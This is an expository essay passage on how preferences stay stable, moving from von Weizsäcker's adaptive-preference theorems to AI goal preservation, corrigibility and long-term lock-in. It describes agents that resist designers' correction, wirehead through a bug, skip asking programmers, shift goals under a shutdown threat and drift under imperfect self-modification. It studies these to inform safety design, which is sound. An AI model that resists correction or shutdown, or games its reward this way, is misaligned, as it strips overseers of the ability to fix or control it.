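Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with a utility function whose weights depend on past consumption. (His formula for the weights drops an exponent, which is restored here.) The strength of habit is a parameter μ, where μ = 0 means fixed tastes. With μ = 0.5, an elasticity of substitution of one half and no built-in bias towards either good, the person ranks baskets by

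w/x₁ + 1/x₂,

where a smaller value is better and w is the ratio of good 1 to good 2 that the person is used to. The larger w is, the more a shortage of good 1 matters.

In the classroom model, a person who consumed x last period has w = x₁/x₂. It follows that this person accepts y in place of x exactly when

x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂ < 2.

A person used to (1, 2) rejects (2, 1), because 1/2 + 2/1 = 2.5. The same person, once used to (2, 1), rejects (1, 2), because the sum is again 2.5.

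The same person also rejects a direct move from (1, 2) to (4, 1), where the sum is 2.25, but will get there in two smaller steps. They accept a move from (1, 2) to (2, 1.4), where the sum is 1.93, and once used to that basket they accept (4, 1), where it is 1.9.

No chain of accepted changes leads from (4, 1) back to (1, 2). If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so every accepted change raises the product x₁x₂. The product rose from 2 to 2.8 to 4 on the way from (1, 2) to (4, 1), and returning would have to lower it.

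### When accepted changes cannot form a circle

An improvement sequence is a finite chain of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before it, judged by the preferences that the earlier basket induces. It is circular if it returns to its starting point. In the example adaptive preferences rule out circles, but they don't do so in general. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with only three baskets:

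| Basket the person is used to | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These preferences are adaptive. A person used to A prefers B to A, and still does after moving to B. The same holds for the moves from B to C and from C to A. Yet A, B, C, A is a circular improvement sequence. No function V can rise with every improvement, because that would require V(A) < V(B) < V(C) < V(A).

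Theorem 1 states that in the classroom model adaptive preferences make every improvement sequence non-circular, given some assumptions that this example cannot meet:

- Continuity: a strict preference survives small changes in the baskets and in the preferences, and ρ(x) changes continuously with x.
- Non-satiation: the person prefers a basket with more of every good.
- Regularity: with two goods, the indifference curves of two different preferences through the same basket either coincide or meet only there. If y contains more of both goods than x, the curve through y under ρ(y) also lies above the curve through x under ρ(x).
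- With more than two goods, regularity must hold in every plane through the origin and two baskets. In addition, whenever x, y, z is an improvement sequence, some mixture of x and z must be able to replace y as the middle step. Von Weizsäcker calls this a triangle inequality.

The proof for two goods works by shortening the sequence. A sequence that returns to its start can't consist entirely of steps towards more of good 1 and less of good 2, so it must reverse direction somewhere. Von Weizsäcker shows that at a reversal the person would already have accepted the basket after it from the basket before it, so we can leave out the one in between. Non-satiation lets us do the same with steps that increase both goods. Repeating this leaves a sequence from x to y and back to x, which the definition of adaptive preferences rules out. For more goods, he uses the triangle inequality to move the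 whole sequence into a plane while keeping its two ends, and the two-good proof then applies.

We can give a much shorter proof if we can measure well-being by a number U(x; q) and compare it across different preferences. The proof assumes that, for a given basket, U is highest under the preferences that basket induces. Accepting a new basket then raises U, and getting used to it doesn't lower U. A sequence of improvements therefore ends with a higher U than it began with, so it cannot return to its start. The longer proof doesn't require comparing one person's well-being under two sets of preferences.

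The converse is easier to prove. If a person wanted y when used to x and x when used to y, then the sequence x, y, x would be a circle. Von Weizsäcker (2014) states the result as an equivalence in the abstract of the published version, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, but the three baskets show how much one half of the equivalence depends on the other assumptions.

### A ranking by what a person can reach

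The product x₁x₂ gives a fixed ranking of baskets, even though the person's preferences keep changing. Theorem 2 gives general conditions under which such a ranking exists. In the classroom model, the conditions are continuity, non-satiation, non-circular improvement sequences and a unique long-run demand. The last condition means that, if prices and income stay constant, purchases converge to a basket that doesn't depend on the person's initial preferences. Under these conditions, there is a continuous function V such that V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improvement sequence leads from x to y. Von Weizsäcker calls V a quasi-utility function. The person's long-run demand is the affordable basket with the highest V.

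The proof starts with a person who is used to x⁰ and shops at prices where x⁰ is affordable but long-run demand is a different basket, x¹. The first purchase is at least as good as x⁰ by the person's present preferences, since x⁰ was available. Each later purchase improves on the previous one for the same reason. The purchases approach x¹, and once they are close enough, the person would accept a jump to x¹ itself. So whenever long-run demand selects x¹ over x⁰, an improvement sequence connects them. A cycle in long-run demand would therefore produce a circular improvement sequence, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. Demand without such cycles satisfies the strong axiom of revealed preference, so by a classical theorem of Samuelson and Houthakker, a utility function, V, generates it.

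V rises in the two-good example. Suppose that at first both goods cost 1, income is 2 and the person is used to (1, 1). The price of good 1 now falls to 0.25.

| Period after the price cut | Ratio the person is used to | Basket bought | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2.67, 1.33) | 3.56 |
| 2 | 2 | (3.31, 1.17) | 3.88 |
| 3 | 2.83 | (3.65, 1.09) | 3.97 |
| 4 | 3.36 | (3.83, 1.04) | 3.99 |
| Long run | 4 | (4, 1) | 4 |

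Purchases of good 1 jump to 2.67 and then rise gradually to 4 as the person's taste adapts. Adaptive preferences always make demand more elastic in the long run than in the short run.

### The conjecture of 1971

In 1971 von Weizsäcker proved an early version of Theorem 2 for two goods and conjectured that long-run utility functions exist more generally. Two goods are a special case because, with only two, choices that never contradict each other over a pair of baskets never form a longer cycle either. Pollak disproved the conjecture in 1976 by showing that, with linear habits, a consumer whose short-run utility is not additive can have long-run demand that no utility function explains.

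Many theorists concluded that the result could not extend beyond two goods, and by von Weizsäcker's own account nobody followed it up. Almost thirty years later, von Weizsäcker (2005) replied in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* with a proof that V exists for any number of goods, in continuous time. He assumed directly that improvement paths are non-circular, and he calls this assumption "adaptive preferences".

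Pollak's counterexample still holds. The theorem helps diagnose such cases, because if its other conditions hold and long-run demand still has no utility function, some improvement path must be circular. The later work derives non-circularity from adaptive preferences, but for more than two goods the derivation also requires the triangle inequality. That condition seems plausible for a person who dislikes detours, though von Weizsäcker offers no direct evidence for it. The 2005 proof also relies on continuity, and he notes that it does not apply to goods that come only in whole units.

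### A Lyapunov function made from order alone

Von Weizsäcker uses V for welfare economics, but −V can naturally be read as a Lyapunov function because it has the two properties such a function needs. With fixed prices and income in the classroom model, every purchase improves on the last, so −V falls at each step until the basket stops changing. Among the affordable baskets, −V is lowest at long-run demand.

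V only ranks baskets, so the product x₁x₂, its square root and its logarithm, which all give the same ranking, would serve equally well. The argument does not depend on how far apart two tastes are, which makes functions of this kind attractive where preferences have no natural distance.

In continuous time, people can move again before they have adapted, so x₁x₂ can fall even when each move is an improvement. Suppose someone used to (1, 1) switches to (3, 0.9) and then immediately to (1.5, 1.5). Both moves are improvements by the old tastes, but x₁x₂ rises from 1 to 2.7 and then falls to 2.25. Von Weizsäcker's continuous-time version of Theorem 1 therefore uses U(x; q), which depends on both the basket and the preferences. He adds the assumption that U never falls while a person gets used to a constant basket. Then U never falls along an improvement path and never exceeds V(x).

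Even where −V works, it does not prove that preferences converge. Theorem 2 can't be used to prove this, because it assumes convergence to a unique basket. In the two-good example we found V without that assumption, but someone with no budget limit could go on accepting larger baskets forever. A fixed budget and continuous demand ensure that purchases can accumulate only at baskets where they would stop changing. If there is only one such basket, purchases converge to it, but if there are several, the one the person reaches can depend on their starting tastes.

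### Two places to stop

Von Weizsäcker discusses this possibility under the heading of path dependency. He draws a budget line that touches one indifference curve of V at a basket A and a higher one at a basket B. Someone used to either basket doesn't want to leave it. A watershed between A and B separates their basins of attraction. An improvement sequence leads from A to B, but at first it runs above the budget line. A person who knew about it could borrow, follow the sequence to a point slightly below B and repay the debt from the savings. Most people will never discover this sequence, because every small step they try from A makes them worse off.

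The same situation arises in the two-good example if we raise μ to 1.5, although von Weizsäcker keeps μ below 1. The person then ranks baskets by w³/x₁ + 1/x₂. Every accepted change raises x₁² + x₂², so preferences are still adaptive and improvement sequences still cannot be circular. If good 1 costs 0.8 and good 2 costs 1, the outcome depends on whether w starts above or below 0.8. From 0.9, w rises to 0.95, 1.04 and 1.19, and the person ends up spending nearly everything on good 1. From 0.7, it falls to 0.65, 0.59 and 0.51, and the person ends up spending nearly everything on good 2, even though good 1 is cheaper and V ranks the other outcome higher. A temporary shock that moves w from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore changes the person's tastes permanently.

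Von Weizsäcker suspects that such traps are common. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, and he guesses that the three systems rank differently under V, so that two of the countries could improve but won't. He also suggests that advertising might be illegitimate if it keeps people at an inferior resting place that they would otherwise leave, as cigarette advertising may do to smokers.

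### Are people like this?

Von Weizsäcker cites broad but indirect evidence. In experiments, people ask more for a coffee mug they own than they would pay for it if they didn't own it. People also stick to default options and buy what they bought before. He counts consumer durables and switching costs in favour of the theory too, because they make present consumption follow past consumption, and he doesn't think the cause matters for welfare economics. But the cause matters a good deal for stability. Someone who stays in a town only because moving is expensive resists change without having adapted to anything, and would leave if moving became free.

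A taste for variety seems to be a problem for von Weizsäcker, and Day's cyclic consumers would violate the definition from one period to the next. He responds by choosing a period long enough to contain the whole cycle, so that a person who alternates between meat and fish consumes a constant mixture. This is reasonable for meals but would be less convincing for a taste that takes ten years to change.

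In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment published alongside the 2014 article, Vanberg (2014) accepts that adaptive preferences capture something important about human psychology. But he notes that habits often form because the behaviour brought a reward, and the theory leaves out rewards. A person who tries a new food and falls ill is unlikely to value it more afterwards. Vanberg also rejects what von Weizsäcker calls an indirect proof, the argument that behaviour would be unpredictable if preferences were anti-adaptive. The argument works only if preferences must be either all adaptive or all anti-adaptive, and people might, for instance, be adaptive about food and anti-adaptive about holidays.

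Vanberg also criticizes what von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way. He finds this plausible for learning the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco, where people may foresee the habit and refuse the first step. He also worries that a welfare economist who relies on V could justify forcing people to make a jump they would reject. Both objections concern V's value as a guide to policy. They do not affect the stability results, because Theorems 1 and 2 do not use the Improvement Axiom.

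### Resistance without return

A person with adaptive preferences resists change at every basket, but no force pulls displaced preferences back to the original tastes regardless of the basket. If advertising shifts q while the basket stays the same, the old tastes return because the basket still induces them. If the basket changes permanently, q converges to the preferences that the new basket induces, and the old tastes no longer appear in the law of motion. When somebody else determines the basket, every basket together with its induced preferences is an equilibrium. In the classroom model these equilibria are semistable, like the resting places of the particle with friction and no spring.

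When people choose their own baskets, prices and income can bring an old taste back. Suppose the price cut in the table ends once the person is used to four units of good 1 for each unit of good 2. The ratio then falls to 2, 1.41 and 1.19 and approaches 1, the only ratio at which purchases can settle at the old prices. The budget pulls purchases back toward this ratio, and habit weakens the pull. In each period, the logarithm of the ratio shrinks to a fraction μ of its previous value. Purchases return at once if μ = 0, while half of the logarithm remains after one period if μ = 0.5 and after 69 periods if μ = 0.99.

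## A maximiser that can rewrite its own utility function

Von Weizsäcker's consumer resists a change out of habit. An agent without habits can also resist one if it can predict what the change would make it do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any sufficiently capable agent will protect its goals for this reason. Suppose an agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. If it can edit its own program, replacing the utility function is one more possible action, which it evaluates with its current utility function. With a different function, it would pursue different outcomes, which would usually score worse by the current one, so it normally declines to make the replacement.

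In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about that paper, Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books. The altered agent would work against everything it used to want. Agents would also resist much milder changes. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), his example is a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible. It resists attempts to make it value checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess.

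### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems and found that it fails for two kinds of agent. At each step t in their model, the agent acts in the world and chooses uₜ₊₁, its utility function for the next step. The environment responds with an observation. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, based on the history so far, and each step of delay multiplies a score's weight by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a future that scores 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

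The preference state is therefore uₜ, and its law of motion is the agent's choice of uₜ₊₁. The agent can modify its utility function in any way at any step. No real agent has this much control over itself, but if this agent refrains from harmful rewrites, a less capable agent that values the future in the same way will too.

The three agents differ in how they value the future.

| Agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy it expects to follow | Response to the option of a rewrite |
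|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | its present one | adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present one | the one it will really have | makes only harmless changes |

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Let u′ be the utility function that scores every history 1. An agent that chooses u′ at every step expects a total utility of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then only needs to make sure nobody changes its utility function back.

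The ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. It therefore assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in self-modification (Theorem 15). Because the agent is indifferent to modifying itself, it may damage its own circuits by accident.

The realistic agent predicts how its modified self would act and scores the result by its present utility function. By Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function u₁. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than one that always acts optimally,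 and the agent doesn't choose it. In the chess example, a realistic agent ignores the bug because a future self satisfied by any move would win fewer games.

An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of the ignorant agent. Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It still allows useful changes, such as faster code that makes the same decisions. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it sends rewards for games the agent hasn't won, because this changes only the utility function's input.

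### A continuum of goals that defend themselves

Suppose a robot divides its time between chess and checkers and wants to spend a share w of it on chess. At each step it scores 1 − (s − w)², where s is the share it actually spends on chess, so it chooses s = w and scores 1. The preference state whose stability we are examining is the number w.

A realistic robot with w = 0.5 considers changing w to 0.7. Its successor would spend 0.7 of its time on chess, which scores only 0.96 when judged with w = 0.5. The loss of 0.04 starts at the next step and continues forever, for a total of 0.04 × 99 = 3.96 out of 100. Any other change to w would also lower the score, so the robot keeps w = 0.5.

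This reasoning works for any starting value. A robot with w = 0.7 would lose 3.96 by its own standard if it changed to 0.5. The law of motion is therefore wₜ₊₁ = wₜ, the discrete version of x′ = 0. Every w is an equilibrium, and the multiplier is 1 everywhere.

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, but we can add an outside disturbance. Suppose a hacker or a hardware fault moves w from 0.5 to 0.7. The robot would have resisted this change beforehand, but now it has just as much reason to keep w at 0.7, so it refuses to change back. The displacement of 0.2 neither grows nor shrinks, so the equilibrium at 0.5 is neutrally stable. Like friction on the particle without a spring, the robot's resistance opposes changes to w but doesn't return it to 0.5.

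An agent that guards its goals well rarely appears to change them, so goal preservation is easily mistaken for a restoring force. An agent that expects damage to its goals could also prepare for it, for example by keeping backup copies. If its goals were changed and later returned, the backups would have restored them, against the wishes of the agent with the changed goals.

The robot keeps w because every change in w changes what it does. In a larger family of utility functions, some changes make no difference to behaviour, and Theorem 16 permits all of them. Suppose the utility function also covers how to play go, but the robot will never choose to start a game. It can rewrite that part as often as it likes without losing any utility, so its preferences about go can drift while its behaviour stays the same. If a fault later makes it start a game, it will play by whatever that part has become.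 Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem holds only for the actions the agent takes, and that later policies may be bad in situations the agent should never reach.

An ignorant robot doesn't even resist changes to w. It may keep w = 0.5 for a thousand steps and then jump to 0.9, since both choices look equally good to it. Nothing limits the size of the jump, so 0.5 need not be Lyapunov stable.

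Of the three, only the hedonistic agent has preferences that return after a disturbance. Its present utility function doesn't affect its choice of the next one, so it can move in one step from any goal to one that every outcome satisfies. If its designers restore the original goal, the agent abandons it again at the next opportunity, so this strong form of stability doesn't preserve that goal. The agent may also move between equally satisfied utility functions, such as one that assigns maximum utility only to what will happen anyway, so the attractor is a set and need not be a single point.

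### A slightly wrong goal and a slightly imperfect optimiser

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calculates how much an imperfect agent can lose.

One case is a perfect optimiser whose utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε at each step. Its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.2 out of 100. The factor of 2 appears because the agent can overrate the worse option by ε and underrate the better one by ε. For example, the correct utility function might give one action 1 and another 0.998, while the agent's gives both 0.999. The agent is then indifferent and may take the worse action at every step, losing 0.002 each time.

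The bound is the same at every step, whether or not the agent can modify itself. A slightly wrong utility function is a displaced preference state, and a perfect optimiser preserves it exactly, so the error neither grows nor gets corrected. Errors in the agent's beliefs can cause a larger loss because they compound over the future it plans for. An error of 0.001 in the probabilities gives a bound of about 18 out of 100, which also doesn't grow with time.

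The result is very different for an agent that has the correct utility function but optimises imperfectly. Suppose that at the start its plan is worth at most ε less than the best possible plan. At step t, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Discounting reduces a loss of δ that begins at step t to γ^(t−1)·δ when valued from the start. This discounted loss must be at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the value of the whole future.

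The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. In the bound for the wrong utility function, ε is an error in each step's score, but in the bound for the imperfect optimiser it is a loss of total discounted value.

| Steps since the start | Slightly wrong utility function | Slightly imperfect optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 229 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 23 |
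| 1,150 | 0.2 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It chooses a successor at every step, and with these numbers the first 1,146 versions act well while all later ones do the worst possible thing. The bad period lowers utility discounted to the start by just under 0.001, but anyone who depends on the agent at step 1,147 gets the worst possible result. With heavier discounting this can happen sooner, after about 88 steps for γ = 0.9.

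This doesn't matter to an agent that really cares so little about the distant future, but it does matter if the designers care about the long run and added the discount factor only to make planning tractable, which Tětek and colleagues think is likely.

The growth comes from discounting, not from self-modification alone. A fixed program with a timer could also act well for 1,146 steps and badly afterwards. Tětek and colleagues get a constant bound for agents that cannot modify themselves, but only by assuming that these agents stay within ε of the optimum in every situation. Self-modification makes this assumption hard to defend, because an agent that gives almost no weight to step 1,147 has little reason to choose successors that will still be within ε of the optimum at that step.

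Both bounds are worst cases, and they measure lost value, not the distance between two sets of preferences. Halving every score in a utility function changes the numbers but not any decision, so the agent loses no value. We therefore can't tell from the bounds alone how far an agent's preferences will move.

Suppose each version of the chess and checkers robot chooses a successor whose w is higher by 0.00002. By any one version's standard, all the future drift reduces utility by only about 0.0008, because the large deviations come late and discounting shrinks them. Every version is therefore within 0.001 of its own optimum, yet after 10,000 steps w has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, the typical displacement after 10,000 steps would be only 0.002, though it would keep growing.

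If a restoring force removes one per cent of the displacement from 0.5 at each step, the same steady error moves w to 0.502 and no further. The drift without that force is another example of the structural fragility of x′ = 0. Theorem 16 describes the case with no error, ε = 0.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent keeps its goals if it predicts how rewriting its utility function would change its behaviour and scores the result by its present one. They don't prove that every rational agent scores outcomes this way, and some philosophers deny that rationality requires it.

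Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal never involves failing to take the means to a goal the agent has. The agent has not yet failed at the goal while it still has it, and after the agent gives it up, failing at it is no longer a failure by the agent's own standard. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that agents will abandon their goals. They claim only that doing so would not be irrational in the sense of choosing unsuitable means.

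A critic in an online debate about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The work takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic places her mistake on the first day because, when she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she must press it to get one.

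The critic has the better argument if wanting a blue wall means wanting it to be blue on the second day, whatever Marian wants by then. The realistic agent's utility function works this way. But one could also build an agent that cares about failing at a goal only while it has that goal. Such an agent would see no loss in giving the goal up, so it would not resist the change, much like the ignorant agent, even though it could predict the effects perfectly. The theorem still holds, but it covers fewer possible agents than Omohundro's argument suggests.

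### When others respond to the agent's goals

The theorem also assumes modification-independence, which means that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on which rewrites it has made. This rules out others treating the agent differently because its goals have changed.

This assumption fails when others can read the agent's goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows the result to its opponents. They leave it alone because they know it will retaliate even when doing so harms it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent in a competitive environment might also rewrite its goals to do better when bargaining, making promises and dealing with blackmail, provided others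 can observe those goals at least in part. Omohundro also mentions a system with few resources that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

In such cases the original utility function is not an equilibrium, because an agent maximising it would replace it. Suppose the owner of a chess club will permanently switch off any robot whose w is below 0.6. A robot at 0.5 can move to 0.6 and lose only 0.01 per step, which is much better than losing everything, so it moves. If the owner then leaves, the robot stays at 0.6, since 0.5 is worse by its new standard, and so a temporary threat has changed its preferences permanently. The agent with a desire for revenge will likewise keep it after the danger has passed, unless it set the desire to expire.

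The talk adds two cases that Omohundro considers unlikely in practice. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the time during which the agent's stored utility function is zero, which the agent would best satisfy by overwriting the stored function with zero.

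### Correction from outside

Both the 2016 theorems and the 2020 bounds leave out people who could correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for their realistic agent. If its designers want to fix a mistake in u₁, the agent will resist. If they built it to learn its values over time, it will want to become an agent that no longer learns.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how this can happen with a deliberately absurd example. An agent gives equal weight, 0.5 each, to baking cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. By its present values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent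 doesn't ask.

Armstrong's alternative is an indifferent agent, which maximises one utility function before an approved change and another after it. It gains nothing by blocking the change or by bringing it about. Indifference removes the agent's resistance to approved changes but adds no restoring force, so whether a displaced goal returns depends on the people who make the changes. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, contrasts the goal-preserving maximiser with an agent that defers to what somebody else wants. Such an agent would have its own reason to accept correction.

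*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes these requirements precise. It gives a test for whether a goal encourages an agent to change its own goal deliberately. The test caps the value the agent expects after a goal change at the value it would expect if the goal stayed the same. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to seek the change. The definitions also cover any agents that the first one has an incentive to create, since an agent that accepted correction could otherwise build a successor that refused it.

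### An agent with several goals

The maximiser has one explicit utility function, and its goals change only if it decides to change them or something damages them. Herd, Read and colleagues argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that this would not be true of an agent that learns as people do. In their account, human motivation works like reinforcement learning, where rewards strengthen the actions that led to them. A person has a mixture of goals, implicit in the strengths of different rewards, rather than a single goal. Anything that predicts a reward can itself become rewarding, which is how people come to want money. Somebody who learns to like mushrooms has changed their preferences without considering whether to, so the goal-preservation argument does not apply.

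Designers could prevent this by fixing the goals in advance, but Herd and colleagues think this makes another problem worse. An agent told to maximise diamonds may reinterpret "diamond" when it learns more physics. The wording of its goal then stays the same, but the outcomes it pursues change. They suspect that people are partly protected from such shifts because they come to value their subgoals for their own sake. A Christian who helped the poor because of their faith may go on doing so after losing it.

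They also discuss a proposal by Richard Loosemore, in which so many concepts carry motivation that a change in one cannot move the whole system quickly. This could resist change but wouldn't necessarily provide a restoring force. If the goals only pull on each other, they behave like the two linked tastes whose weights converge. A single displaced goal moves back towards the rest, but the group can settle somewhere new.

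Herd and colleagues agree that an agent could avoid deliberately changing its goals by using its current ones to score predicted outcomes, but they doubt that this would work well in practice. Predicting the outcome of every action takes a lot of computation, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. For the rest they rely on learned associations, which can make a rewrite attractive. For example, someone who has enjoyed new pleasures before may be drawn to a device that promises constant ecstasy, even though it would end their interest in everything they now care about. Herd and colleagues suggest that an agent might guide its thoughts with quick associations but choose its actions with full predictions. They conclude that preventing such changes seems possible in principle but may be prohibitively difficult.

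Omohundro expects a self-improving agent to resolve conflicts among its goals. Circular preferences would waste its resources, so it has a reason to remove them. He describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for agents that improve themselves. Even if he is right, the attraction is towards consistency, not any particular goal. The agent resembles an aircraft whose nose comes back into line after a disturbance but whose heading stays changed. It ends up with a consistent utility function, but which one depends on the preferences it started with and what happened along the way.

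Nobody has shown that an agent with several goals would follow this path. It might keep its goals in balance, or one might take over as the agent reflects on itself and edits its program. People who raise the objection admit they don't know which would happen. Humans are the usual example of agents that keep several goals in balance, but they live for only a few decades and have little ability to rewrite themselves.

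## A system that pulls its goals back towards a reference

A maximiser that can rewrite its own utility function judges a displaced goal by that same goal, so it has no reason to undo the displacement. A restoring force on goals needs three parts: a reference state that does not move with the agent, a comparison of the present goal with that reference, and a process that reduces the difference. Let w again be the share of its time that the chess and checkers robot wants to spend on chess, and let r be the reference. One line then contains all three parts:

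wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − a(wₙ − r)

At every step, the process subtracts a fraction a of the difference wₙ − r from wₙ. Suppose r = 0.5, a = 0.1, and a fault moves w from 0.5 to 0.7.

| System | Next value of w | w after 10 steps | w after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | w − 0.1(w − 0.5) | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Reference moves with the goal | w − 0.1(w − w) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No comparison | w − 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |
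| No correction | w | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The robot that doesn't compare w with the reference subtracts 0.02 at every step, which is the right size for the first correction. After ten steps w is exactly 0.5 and the robot appears to be corrected. But it can't detect that it should stop, so it keeps subtracting, and w reaches its lower limit after 35 steps.

A reference that follows the goal slowly is harder to notice. Suppose that at each step w closes ten per cent of the gap to r, while r closes one per cent of the gap to w. After the fault, both settle at 0.518, which looks like an almost complete recovery. But each further push of 0.2 in the same direction adds about 0.018, so eleven pushes shift the goal by 0.2, as far as a single push would with no restoring force.

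### Copies that repair each other

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions could pursue a fixed goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years once there is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely or good. Part of their argument is that writing preserves too little of a goal, since we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution could instead store whole minds, such as emulated human brains or AI systems that had discussed the goal and its edge cases with the founders.

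The simplest way to protect stored information is to keep several copies and use the majority value. Suppose a system stores each bit of a goal three times, and each copy has a chance p of flipping during a day. Every evening the system compares the copies and overwrites any that differs from the other two. The bit is lost only if at least two copies flip on the same day. Exactly two flip with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, which is far worse than real hardware, the chance of losing the bit on a given day is about 3 in a million.

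Most of this protection comes from the repair, because copies without repair can resist damage but not undo it. If nobody repairs the copies for 1,000 days, each has a 43 per cent chance of being wrong, and the majority has a 40 per cent chance. Daily repair reduces the chance of losing the bit over the same period to 0.3 per cent.

The three copies of a bit have eight possible states. If the correct value is 0, the repair turns the four states with at most one error into 000 and the other four into 111. Both 000 and 111 are asymptotically stable, and the original goal's basin of attraction consists of the states in which most copies are correct. Outside that basin, the repair just as reliably overwrites any remaining correct copy, because the reference is the majority value and changes whenever the majority does.

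At this error rate, three copies would not be enough for a long text, since a goal of a million bits would lose about three bits a day. Five copies reduce the daily chance of losing any given bit to about 1 in 100 million, and seven reduce it to about 35 in a trillion. Finnveden and colleagues add that better codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage.

These methods require digital storage. If the copies held w as a continuous quantity, each would pick up a slightly different error and no two would match. Averaging them would keep them close to each other, but their common value would drift, as it can with the two linked tastes. The methods also assume that errors are independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole computer. An institution would therefore spread its copies across the Earth and replace any that it lost. Finnveden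 and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the goal.

### The same text with another meaning

An institution can preserve the text of its goal perfectly and still end up pursuing something else. Suppose the goal is to preserve democracy. The institution's AI systems have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn may alter what they count as democracy. The stored texts still match, so error correction finds nothing to repair. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that although error correction guarantees that a program runs correctly, a system's values can still shift because it has correctly processed new information. The risk is greater if an AI's values are spread across many heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to be, than if they are contained in a separate utility function.

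The main proposal is to use a stored copy of the original AI system as the reference. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy and asks it to judge. This judge has had no experiences that could have changed its values, but it must learn enough about the present world to understand the case, and the briefing might influence its verdict. The institution therefore starts many judges, gives them different summaries with the arguments in different orders, and lets them compare their views. If a verdict depends on the order of the arguments, this suggests that the briefing influenced it.

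The institution can also use less-informed copies of a system to check more-informed ones. A less-informed copy might receive an accurate summary of the other's current goals and recognise that they break a rule neither copy was ever meant to break. The institution frequently returns systems that do routine work to a tested state, while systems that need long experience work under the supervision of less experienced ones.

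A reset is a correction with a = 1. If the robot's w rises by 0.00002 per step, a reset every 500 steps keeps it within 0.01 of the reference. But each reset also erases whatever else the robot has learned since the last one.

Having several systems vote can remove random drift, but it does little against an argument that persuades all of them. Suppose three systems each have a 0.001 chance of misjudging a case. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 3 cases per million. If one in ten of each system's errors has a cause that misleads all three, the majority is wrong in about 100 cases per million.

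A checker that studies everything another system has learned may drift in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that many checkers could each examine a small part of the system's mind, or look for signs of changed goals without seeing the information that changed them. Both methods depend on tools for interpreting an AI's internal computations.

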